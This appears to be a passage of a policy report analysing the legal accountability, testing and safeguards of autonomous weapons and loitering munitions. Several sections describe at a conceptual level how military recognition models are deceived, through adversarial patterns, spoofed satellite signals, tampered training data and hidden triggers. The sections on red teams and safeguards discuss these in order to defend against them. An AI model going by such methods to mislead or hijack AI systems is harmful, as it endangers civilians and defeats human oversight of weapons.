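But the possibility that machines will err less is not evidence that they do. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board", so they had no record to examine. A fair test would give people and machines the same missions in the same conditions, let an enemy try to deceive both, and count the mistaken attacks. The enemy is necessary because tricks that fool a model may not fool a person, or vice versa. No army appears to have published such a test.

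A lower error rate could also encourage armies to attack more often. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack but its low cost leads an army to launch three times as many attacks, the number of wrong attacks rises by 50 per cent. If the army launches the same number of attacks as before, wrong attacks fall by half, which would be a strong reason to use the machine.

Schmitt and Thurnher's argument is thus compatible with the claim that errors matter more in war. They asked which weapons would harm fewer civilians overall, while the claim is about what happens after an error. The deadlier each mistake is, the more lives a reliable machine could save and an unreliable one could take.

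### Civilian fleets and soldiers on police duty

Faults in civilian machines can kill more people in total than faults in weapons. Suppose a company sends a faulty update to a million driverless cars, and each car has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal crash before the company can withdraw the update. If each crash kills one person, about 200 people die. That is more than the 120 deaths in the earlier example of 40 faulty drones, although each drone was far more likely than each car to kill somebody.

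The claim that errors matter more in war therefore holds only for the harm caused by a given error. A small number of weapons is not necessarily a greater public danger than a very large number of cars. The car company does have two advantages, because it can tell drivers to stop using the cars and does not usually face an enemy trying to make them crash.

The line between policing and war can also be hard to draw. The men who fired in Gibraltar were soldiers, but the Court expected them to show the caution of "law enforcement personnel in a democratic society". The rules depend on the situation and the task, not on whether the people firing are soldiers. An army occupying foreign territory has to keep public order there, even if it is still fighting enemy forces. Its soldiers may face a riot, when they should generally follow the police standard, and later the same day an ambush, when they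 may shoot enemy fighters on sight. Lawyers often disagree about cases in between, such as a raid on the home of a suspected fighter in a quiet town.

People on patrol can adapt when the situation changes, though they may misjudge it. A drone set to attack armed men will apply the same setting in war and in peace unless somebody changes it. A camera cannot solve this problem, because a man with a rifle may look the same whether he is fighting a battle or guarding a shop. An army that used the same drone for both tasks would therefore risk another kind of error, in which the software could recognise the rifle correctly but the operator had chosen the wrong rules.

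## Who answers for a malfunctioning, deceived or hijacked weapon

Suppose country A, at war with country B, sends a loitering munition to destroy armoured vehicles at a depot outside one of B's towns. The drone instead hits a bus in the town and kills 12 civilians. A software fault may have made it classify the bus as an armoured vehicle. B may have transmitted a false satellite signal that shifted the drone's search area into the town. Or a hacker working for B may have taken control of the drone and aimed it at the bus.

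Someone may be responsible for the deaths under three kinds of law. Under the law of state responsibility, a country that breaks international law owes reparation, usually to another country. Criminal law punishes individuals. Civil liability lets victims claim money from whoever harmed them, such as a government or a manufacturer. The table gives the most likely answers, though lawyers dispute several of them.

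| | Software fault | False signal from B | Takeover by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state is responsible? | A, if the strike broke the law of war | B for the diversion, and A if it ignored known interference | B, and A if it neglected the drone's security |
| Who may have committed a crime? | Anyone in A who knew the drone would hit civilians | Anyone in B who meant it to hit civilians or knew it would | The hacker and whoever gave the order |
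| Can the victims claim money in court? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

### The state that sent the weapon

A state is responsible when conduct attributed to it breaks one of its obligations under international law. This test comes from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats some of them as binding custom.

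The drone's operators belong to A's armed forces, so the launch counts as A's conduct even though software selected the bus as the target. A can be responsible without having meant any harm, unless the rule it broke requires intent, as Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* explains.

It is harder to say whether the strike broke a rule. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, concludes that states are always responsible under the law of war when their weapons malfunction. Maxime Nijs of Ghent University takes a more lenient view of honest mistakes. He argues in Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026) that a drone sent against a military headquarters does not break the rule of distinction merely because it hits civilians.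 If Nijs is right, A would be responsible for hitting the bus only if it had done something wrong before the strike, such as ignoring poor test results.

If B's hacker had full control of the drone, the strike was B's attack. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, whoever "wrests control" of a weapon is responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. If A had left the command link unprotected, it might still be responsible for that failure. If the hacker belonged to a criminal gang with no ties to a government, the strike itself may not count as any state's conduct. If A and B were still fighting over the controls when the drone hit the bus, it may be impossible to hold either responsible, according to the manual.

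### Force majeure

A state that has broken an obligation can sometimes plead force majeure. The Commission's articles require an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether the plea is available in war at all. Treaties from 1907 and 1977 make a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces, which some read as ruling out excuses. But an arbitral tribunal accepted force majeure when France claimed for lighthouses that Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and that enemy forces later destroyed. Albader thinks a state could in principle use the plea in war, but that it should never succeed for an autonomous weapon. She tests it against each condition:

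| Condition | Software fault | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Irresistible force or unforeseen event | Not met, because earlier malfunctions have warned states | Not met. The state may be unable to prevent every hack, but it could have chosen not to use the weapon |
| Beyond the state's control | Not met, because the state chose to deploy the weapon | Possibly met in extreme cases, such as an insurrection |
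| Compliance materially impossible | Possibly met, if the fault is beyond repair | Possibly met, if the state cannot regain control |
| State did not contribute | Depends on the facts | Arguably met, because the hackers are outsiders |
| State did not assume the risk | Not met | Not met |

The case is strongest when somebody knew about the fault or should have known. In 1906, French sailors at gunnery practice accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because it had been careless. If A's engineers knew that the drone confused buses with armoured vehicles and did not tell the operators, A could not call the strike unforeseen. The Patriot office had likewise known about the clock error for two weeks before Dhahran.

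The argument is weaker for a fault that nobody could have found. Every machine can malfunction, and if knowing this made every fault foreseeable, no state could plead force majeure for a malfunction. The fact that A could have kept the drone on the ground is not enough to defeat the plea either. According to a UN study, the plea might cover bombs that fall from a military aircraft in distress, even though the air force could have kept that aircraft on the ground too.

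Albader relies most on assumption of risk. Her best comparison is a 1972 treaty that requires states to pay for any damage on Earth caused by objects they launch into space, even if they were not at fault. But those states agreed to a written rule, and no such rule exists for autonomous weapons. Albader urges states to create a framework that makes them assume the risk, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.

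She adds that force majeure cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may never depart from it, and she counts distinction as one. The International Court of Justice called the basic rules of the law of war "intransgressible" in 1996 but declined to decide whether they were peremptory. The International Law Commission included them in a list of peremptory norms in 2022, which strengthens her argument. The plea would therefore probably fail for the bus, and it would certainly fail if A had ignored a known fault. Under Nijs's reading, A might not need the plea, because a careful attack that went wrong would not have broken the rule of distinction.

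### Why an accident may not be a crime

To convict someone of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Civilian deaths alone cannot prove a crime, because the law of war permits some of them. Whether a soldier committed murder or made a terrible mistake depends largely on what the soldier chose and knew.

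Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, lies between intent and carelessness. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, cite a 2012 International Criminal Court judgment as ruling that recklessness is not enough for a conviction. But in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Ordinary carelessness does not lead to liability, but Ford writes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that gross negligence can, if the conduct is "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards".

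The difference between recklessness and knowledge matters for weapons with known error rates. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in ten, and a commander who has read the results launches one anyway. He is reckless, but he does not know that this drone will attack a civilian vehicle. If he launches 50, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 99.5 per cent. A prosecutor could then argue that he knew civilians would die, though not which ones. It is unclear whether a court would add the launches together in this way.

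It is also harder to blame the person who switched a weapon on when more time passes before it does harm. Ford compares two operators. One launches a missile that destroys an obviously civilian aircraft ten seconds later. The other activates an autonomous weapon in January, and it shoots down an airliner in April. The first operator clearly caused the deaths. To judge the second, a court would have to ask how the weapon was programmed to tell civilian aircraft from military ones, how well it did so, and whether the commander understood its limits.

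Developers are even harder to hold responsible for war crimes. A war crime requires an armed conflict, and engineers often finish their work before one begins. Ford cites McFarland and McCormack, who found no international judgment that convicted anyone of a war crime for acts before a conflict started. Even an engineer who deliberately built a weapon to kill civilians could argue in his defence that he built it before the conflict.

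The knowledge needed to foresee an accident may be spread among several people. An engineer might know only that the model has trouble with buses, the planner only that the drone will fly near a town, and the operator only that the software is approved. Each may be somewhat careless, but none of them knows that the drone will kill civilians.

The same thing can happen without an autonomous weapon. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Equipment failures had cut the crew off from information, and when they entered the coordinates of their intended target, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an empty field. They picked the hospital because it resembled the description they had received. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.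 Médecins Sans Frontières had called for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

The takeover leaves less doubt about who committed the crime. A hacker who aims the drone at a bus full of civilians attacks them intentionally, while the operators who launched it had no such intent. Finding the hacker and proving what he did is difficult.

### What command responsibility adds

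Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if he had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. For military commanders, the Rome Statute uses "should have known" instead of "had reason to know".

This clearly covers soldiers who use a drone to murder civilians while their commander ignores it. It is less clear whether it covers a drone that goes wrong by itself. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon (a program that finds and attacks computer targets) can count as a subordinate. Like a soldier, it makes its own decisions within a system of command through which the commander can train, monitor and correct it. If the argument works for a program, it should also work for a drone.

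Ford doubts that command responsibility applies to autonomous weapons. He accepts that the word "subordinate" can cover a thing as well as a person, but he argues that effective control means one side gives orders and the other obeys. If a weapon is so autonomous that it may not obey, that relationship no longer exists, although the commander could still be directly responsible for deploying it.

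Another obstacle is that the subordinate must have committed a crime. A drone has no intent or knowledge, so it is hard to see how its attack on a bus could be a war crime that its commander failed to prevent. Courts could avoid this by looking only at the result, but then a commander might go to prison for a crime that nobody committed.

The doctrine does make it riskier for commanders to ignore warnings. According to Ford, a commander who has learned that a weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters has reason to know what may happen. Knowing of a slight risk is not enough, since every weapon carries one.

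### Money for the victims and "war torts"

State responsibility would rarely help the families of the people on the bus directly. It mainly gives B a claim against A, and B may trade that claim away in a peace agreement. The families could sue, but courts usually protect foreign states from claims over what their armed forces do in war, and A's own law may also protect it.

Families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because US law excludes claims arising from combat. The exclusion also protected the companies, so the court never had to decide whether Aegis was defective.

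In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to pay for serious violations of the law of war caused by their autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. She called the idea "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay, even if it is not a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

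Under this system, the families would not have to find a guilty engineer or commander, and A would have a financial reason to correct faults. If a fault will probably kill ten civilians and A must pay $500,000 for each death, A can expect to pay about $5 million. It would save money by fixing the fault for $2 million, but if the repair cost $8 million, it would save money by leaving the fault in place and paying the families. Payments can therefore turn civilian deaths into an ordinary expense, unless criminal law and the duty to take precautions still apply.

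Another objection is that states would have to agree to the system, and those that kill the most civilians have the least reason to agree. Careful states might then pay while careless ones did not. A rule that the launching state always pays would also benefit an enemy who diverts weapons, because A would pay for the damage caused by B's false signal. A could try to recover the money from B, but only with evidence that B had sent the signal. The proposal works best for the software fault, where the state that pays can also correct the weapon.

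### Lawful tricks and forbidden ones

B may generally try to deceive A's drone. The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, and false electronic signals are also ruses. But a ruse must still comply with the law's other rules, including those that protect civilians.

The law of war forbids perfidy, which means pretending to have legal protection in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy who respects it. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the people who come to accept their surrender. If armies did this regularly, soldiers would be afraid to accept a surrender.

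A printed pattern might make a drone label a soldier as a civilian or a Red Cross worker. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks whether this is perfidy if the soldier then attacks. He leans towards no, because only a human can believe that someone is protected, while a machine follows its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the false label persuades a human operator to call off a strike.

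A soldier who wears a pattern that fools a drone's recognition software may not know which label the software gives him. Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a T-shirt with a pattern that prevents a recognition system from detecting its wearer. A soldier who wears it wants the software to miss him, which is close to ordinary camouflage. Choosing a pattern because it made the software label him "Red Cross" would be different from camouflage.

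Kwik's distinction between people and machines would put real medics in more danger. If soldiers could lawfully pose as medics to deceive software, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the label "medic". The ban on perfidy exists to prevent this kind of distrust. It would therefore make more sense to treat deceiving a drone as deceiving the commander who set it to spare medics.

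### When deception is itself an attack

Kwik mainly asks whether a person who deceives a weapon becomes the attacker. This matters because only an attacker has to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. Everyone else has lighter duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

The law defines an attack as an act of violence. A printed pattern or a radio signal is not violent in itself, but neither is computer code, and many lawyers now treat a cyber operation as an attack if it will foreseeably injure people or damage objects. Kwik applies the same test to the deception of AI. The result depends on what the deceiver wants and can foresee:

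| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Hit its owner's forces | Yes, so the deceiver must also protect nearby civilians |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its ammunition on anything else | Yes, if injury or damage is foreseeable |
| Become less accurate | Only if injury or damage is foreseeable |
| Overlook a real target | Probably not, and there is little extra danger to civilians |

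The case in the third row has a precedent from before AI. During the Second World War, Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably the British only wanted to draw the bombs away from their intended targets, but this meant the bombs would land elsewhere.

Someone who tampers with training data months before a battle may be unable to foresee where the weapon will be when it makes a mistake. A person who plants a hidden trigger is more likely to count as an attacker, because he can choose when to use it.

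The *Oslo Manual* takes a narrower view than Kwik. It holds a person who interferes with a weapon responsible as an attacker if he chooses the target or intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees indiscriminate strikes, he may break his general duty of care, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker. Kwik objects that even a careful owner often cannot detect the deception in time. If the deceiver has no duty to count the civilians at risk, it might be that nobody counts them.

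William Boothby, formerly deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, also uses control of the weapon to decide who the attacker is. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he finds it difficult to call merely deflecting a weapon an attack, because the violence still comes from the state that fired it. But he accepts that someone who takes complete control of a weapon and uses it to cause harm becomes the attacker.

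### A false signal that steers a weapon into a town

The disagreement affects what B must do before it transmits a false signal to protect its depot. If B instead steers the drone into the town to kill civilians and blame A, it has made those civilians the object of an attack. Kwik, Boothby and the *Oslo Manual* would all hold B responsible, and those who gave the order could be guilty of a war crime.

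More often, B will only want the drone to miss. It may know that drones given false positions tend to drift east, towards the town. Nijs considers a similar case, in which a state jams incoming drones and one hits an apartment building. He argues that jamming explosive drones is an attack if the state can foresee that some will crash and cause harm. The attack is directed at the drones, which are lawful military targets, so the deaths in the building are incidental and the rule of proportionality applies to them. The state must also consider any other available defences, such as guns, that would put fewer civilians at risk.

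This would require B to compare the people at the depot with those in the town. If a false signal could just as easily send the drone over empty fields to the west, B would have to send it that way. Under Boothby's approach, B would have only its general duties to spare civilians, which would still forbid an obviously reckless diversion but not require this comparison.

Nijs and Kwik have the better argument, because people in the town are in the same danger whether B picks their street or only knows that the drone will come down somewhere nearby. However, B may have only seconds to act, and the law requires only feasible precautions. B can meet most of its duty in advance by deciding where it may transmit false signals and working out which way drones are likely to go.

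Nijs thinks A must also take feasible steps to make its drones resistant to known interference, such as giving them a second means of navigation. But he argues that A need not count the civilians whom B's jamming may kill, because the jamming is a separate attack by B. This is hard to reconcile with his view that B is responsible for deaths it can foresee, because A may be able to foresee the same deaths when it sends GPS-guided drones towards a heavily jammed town. Civilians would be better protected if both sides had to count them.

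If the drone comes down in a neutral country, the deceiver's intent matters less for some rules than for others. Just Security concludes that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty when Ukrainian drones strayed into them in March and May 2026, even if it diverted the drones by accident, because violating sovereignty does not require intent. According to the same analysis, Russia could not plead force majeure, since its own interference contributed to the incursions. After those in March, it also had reason to foresee more, which supports a finding that it broke the law of neutrality.

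The article's conclusion is more tentative on whether Russia used force against the Baltic states. It argues that force "against" a state implies some purpose, though knowingly disregarding the danger could be enough. All of these conclusions assume that Russian interference, rather than a wrongly entered route, sent the drones off course.

In most such cases, it will be hard to prove what happened. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, describes a state that hacks an incoming missile and redirects it to accuse the sender of a war crime. Investigators later cannot tell whether the missile would have done more or less harm without the hack. Kwik points out that probably only the weapon's owner can work out what happened to it. But the owner has an interest in blaming the enemy, so outsiders will have reason to doubt its account unless they can examine the records themselves.

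### How this differs from a civilian accident

In October 2023 a driverless car owned by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The driverless car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software. US authorities later fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

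A regulator could take the cars off the road because they were unsafe, without anyone having to prove that an engineer meant to hurt her, and the company had to report the crash. People injured by a defective product can often claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, and a 2024 European Union directive makes clear that software counts as a product. After an airliner crashes, international rules call for an investigation that aims to prevent further accidents and normally ends in a public report.

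Armed forces have some equivalents:

| In peacetime | Military equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Victims sue the maker of a faulty product | The armed forces may have claims against the maker under their contract | Foreign victims usually cannot sue successfully |
| An outside regulator can ban an unsafe machine | Military lawyers and testers review weapons | They usually work for the same government that wants the weapon |
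| A regulator can force a recall | Commanders can withdraw or repair weapons | No outside body can order them to |
| Investigators publish accident reports | The armed forces investigate themselves and sometimes publish the results | They can keep the findings secret |
| Courts award compensation | Governments make voluntary payments | Victims have no right to the money |

The US Army put its Patriots on standby after one shot down the British Tornado. This worked much like a recall, but the Army made the decision itself. The Navy published its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown, which had endangered its own aircrew. The Pentagon kept its report on the school in Minab secret, and the families there had no power to force its release.

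Armed forces have a reason to keep failures secret, because an enemy who read a detailed report on how a drone failed would learn how to make it fail again. Civilian companies have trade secrets too, but regulators can usually inspect those secrets in confidence. Armed forces could let an independent body examine their failures in confidence and publish its conclusions without the technical details.

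Voluntary payments are the most direct help that victims of a military accident are likely to get. Governments usually make them without admitting legal liability and can decide whom to pay and how much. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed, and the Afghan families had to accept what the US military offered. In 1996 the United States had agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage earner killed on the Iranian airliner and $150,000 for each other victim, but that was to settle a case Iran's government had brought at the International Court of Justice.

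## Testing, technical safeguards and rules

Armed forces try to prevent unintended deaths by testing their weapons, building in safeguards and asking lawyers to review them. How far anyone can trust a weapon depends largely on what the tests can show.

### What a run of successful tests proves

If a drone flies 100 test missions without attacking a wrong target, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. A drone with a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target on each mission would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing all 100 without doing so.

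Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fails on one mission. If missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore satisfies this equation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

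| Missions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | About 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 334 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

So testers who want to show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 missions need about 30,000 missions without a failure. At 20 missions a day, that takes more than four years. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 missions in total. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large army, as in Scharre's example of attacks on friendly forces.

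The result applies only to the version of the software that the testers flew. Retraining a recognition model can change any of its weights, so strictly the count should start again after each update. In practice, testers can rerun old cases on the new version to check whether it still handles them, but this doesn't show whether it has new faults.

Simulating 30,000 missions is far cheaper, but a simulator contains only the conditions its programmers thought of. The programmers who overlooked the effect of the date line on the F-22 would probably have left it out of a simulator too. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has urged caution about tests based on "realistic simulations".

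The mix of test conditions matters as much as the number of test missions. If only 300 of the 30,000 missions take place in snow, the highest plausible failure rate in snow is 1 in 100. An army also seldom knows years ahead where it will fight, and according to ARI, an American advocacy group, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well over Russia or Germany.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure their reliability in operations. A weapon's subsystems may interact unpredictably, and missions bring situations that nobody expected. Testing the complete weapon can catch only the interactions that occur during the tests.

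### Why an enemy defeats the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the weapon will meet each kind of situation about as often in battle as in the tests. Snow and fog occur regardless of the weapon's weaknesses, so testers can allow for them by matching the test conditions to the expected climate, but an enemy looks for situations that the testers missed.

Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 makes a drone attack the wrong object. Testers who try 30,000 random scenes have a 74 per cent chance of finding no such scene. Without an enemy, this would hardly matter, because the drone would rarely meet such a scene in use either. But an enemy who discovers one can recreate it wherever he expects a drone. The failure rate there then rises from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

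More random trials do not solve this, and they would almost never reveal a hidden trigger. Armed forces therefore also use red teams, specialists who act as the enemy and search for weaknesses. A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but if it finds none, it has shown only that those specialists could not find one in the time they had. No formula can convert that result into the probability that an enemy will also fail.

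The enemy also keeps learning after the tests end, for instance from captured drones, so test results go out of date even if the software doesn't change.

### What each safeguard stops and costs

Since tests cannot rule out failure, designers also try to limit the harm that a failing weapon can do.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated signals | Forged orders and forged satellite signals | Jamming, and genuine signals that an enemy records and rebroadcasts | Protecting and distributing keys |
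| Several independent sensors | A fault or trick that affects one sensor | Anything that misleads all of them | Weight, money and missed targets |
| Limits on area and time | Attacks outside the intended place and period | Wrong attacks within the limits | Real targets that move away |
| Self-destruction | Later attacks by a weapon that found no target | Attacks before the timer runs out | Danger to anyone near the explosion |
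| Human supervision | Errors that an operator notices in time | Errors that the operator overlooks or shares | A working link and the operator's attention |

Authentication works only while the secret keys stay secret. Cools and Maathuis mention that it is difficult to store a private key securely and to send keys by radio. With public-key signatures, a drone that only checks orders needs no secret key, so an enemy who opens the wreck cannot use its contents to forge an order. A drone that signs its own reports carries a secret key, which the enemy might extract.

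Adding a second sensor helps most if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a drone has a camera and a heat sensor that each mistake 1 harmless object in 100 for a target, and it attacks only if both agree. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong about 1 harmless object in 10,000. But if 1 in 500 fools both, as a tractor with a warm engine might, the drone attacks harmless objects at least 20 times as often as it would with independent errors.

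Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the drone miss more real targets. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of them, only about 90 per cent will be detected by both. An army hunting lorries can probably accept this, but an air-defence battery that waits for two sensors to agree may let a missile through.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the size of the search area. Suppose there are 50 harmless vehicles per square kilometre and the false positive rate is 1 per cent. A drone that searches a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres passes about 630 harmless vehicles and raises about six false alarms. Halving the radius cuts the area to a quarter and the false alarms to one or two.

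A drone must know its location to obey a geographic limit, but it may get its location wrong if an enemy is spoofing its satellite receiver. A time limit is more reliable if the timer starts at launch and ignores satellite signals, which can carry false dates.

When the time runs out, the drone can blow itself up or disarm its warhead and crash. Disarming is safer for people below, but blowing up the drone destroys its computer, so the enemy cannot study the model and design decoys to fool it. Either mechanism can fail, and a drone that blows up too early may kill the crew who launched it.

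A human supervisor can prevent errors that no sensor or timer would catch, but needs time to decide. ARI wants the US Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defensive systems that must react immediately.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds. If it recognises a vehicle from 1 kilometre away, the average distance CSIS reports for Ukraine, it takes 36 seconds to reach the vehicle, so the rule would hinder the army little. A Scud travels more than 8 kilometres in five seconds, which is why missile defences would need the exemption.

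Five seconds may still be too short for the operator. ARI itself warns that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people have to keep up with fast machines, partly because of automation bias. Supervising more weapons also leaves less time for each decision. Suppose one person supervises 40 drones, each drone raises an alarm every ten minutes, and checking an alarm properly takes 30 seconds. The operator then has 20 minutes of work every ten minutes, and must either approve some attacks without looking or keep half the drones waiting.

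### Recall and the radio link

An operator with a radio link can call off an attack if a school bus drives up to the target. But an enemy can jam the link, try to break in through it or use its signals to locate the drone or its operator. A weapon without a link avoids these dangers, but nobody can recall it. ARI considers the military case for autonomy strongest where communications are unreliable, but points out that the human fail-safe is missing there.

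Designers who keep the link must decide what the weapon should do if it loses contact with its operator. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, jamming does not protect the target, but the operator cannot call off a mistaken attack.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, of which 10 choose a wrong target. The enemy jams 60 of the links, and errors are equally common among jammed and unjammed drones. Operators whose links still work stop 80 per cent of the wrong attacks and none of the correct ones. With these invented figures, the three designs give the following averages:

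| Design | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off when it loses the link | 36 | 0.8 |
| Continues when it loses the link | 90 | 6.8 |
| Has no link | 90 | 10 |

Letting jammed drones continue gives the army 54 more correct attacks and six more wrong ones. That may be acceptable over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago, where a wrong attack probably just wastes a warhead. Over a town, six wrong attacks could kill dozens of people. An army could set its drones to continue when jammed only over certain areas, but the drones would again have to know their true position.

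Jamming the operator's link stops a weapon that needs permission for each attack, but not one that attacks unless the operator forbids it.

A drone could also carry a receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. The drone would not have to transmit, so the enemy could not locate it by its signals, and an intruder who forged the order could only waste the drone. The operator would not see the target, so he could not correct the drone if it misidentified the target, but he could still stop it if he learned of a ceasefire.

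Both sides in Ukraine use another partial solution, drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video and orders without radio, so a distant jammer cannot disrupt it. However, the drone can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and the fibre can snag or break.

### Maximum failure rates for mines

International law already sets maximum failure rates for one kind of weapon that cannot be recalled once deployed. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 1980) regulates landmines, including anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery. No more than 10 per cent of these anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.

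Each mine must also have a backup called self-deactivation, which permanently disables the mine when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If the full 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in only 1 per cent of those. A battery running down can achieve this because it needs no order, sensor or software, which makes it a fail-safe in the strict sense.

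The limits suit testing under the 3/*n* rule. Testers need 29 trials without a failure to show that fewer than 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, and about 3,000 for the limit of 1 in 1,000. An enemy has little reason to interfere, since he also wants the mines to stop working.

But these numbers concern only how long a mine stays dangerous. A mine that meets the standard can still kill a child on its fifth day. Most states have since joined a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. A maximum rate of wrong attacks by drones would be much harder to write into law, because the rate changes with the place, the season and how the enemy tries to deceive the drones.

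Governments could more easily agree on limits for the parts of a drone that work like a mine's timer. They could specify how many loitering munitions may remain armed after their time limit, or how many may fail to carry out a valid order to abort, and testers could measure both.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

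The article sets no maximum failure rate, prescribes no tests and does not require states to publish their reviews. Each state judges its own weapons, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

Reviewers also need to know which legal judgments the software will make. Cools and Maathuis found no practical way for software to imitate the judgment that proportionality requires. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a drone on the assumption that it will weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and the people who plan the attack have to weigh them before launch.

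Software updates make it unclear when a weapon counts as new. If lawyers review only the first version of a recognition model, they may miss quite different behaviour in later versions. But reviewing every version in full could make a correction arrive too late, as the Patriot software did at Dhahran. A sensible rule would require a new review when an update changes what the weapon can attack or makes its test results noticeably worse.

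Governments have not settled how to review modified weapons. In Geneva in September 2026, the American and French delegations both said that these reviews needed more work, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### American policy in 2026

Directive 3000.09 is more specific about testing than Article 36. It requires the US Department of Defense to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and to test them again after software changes. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator what to do. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off.

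The 2012 version also prohibited semi-autonomous drones from starting to select their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the department can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive requires developers to minimise failures but sets no maximum failure rate, so officials must decide whether one wrong attack in 100 missions is low enough. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a far weaker standard than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

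In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to have it reviewed every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

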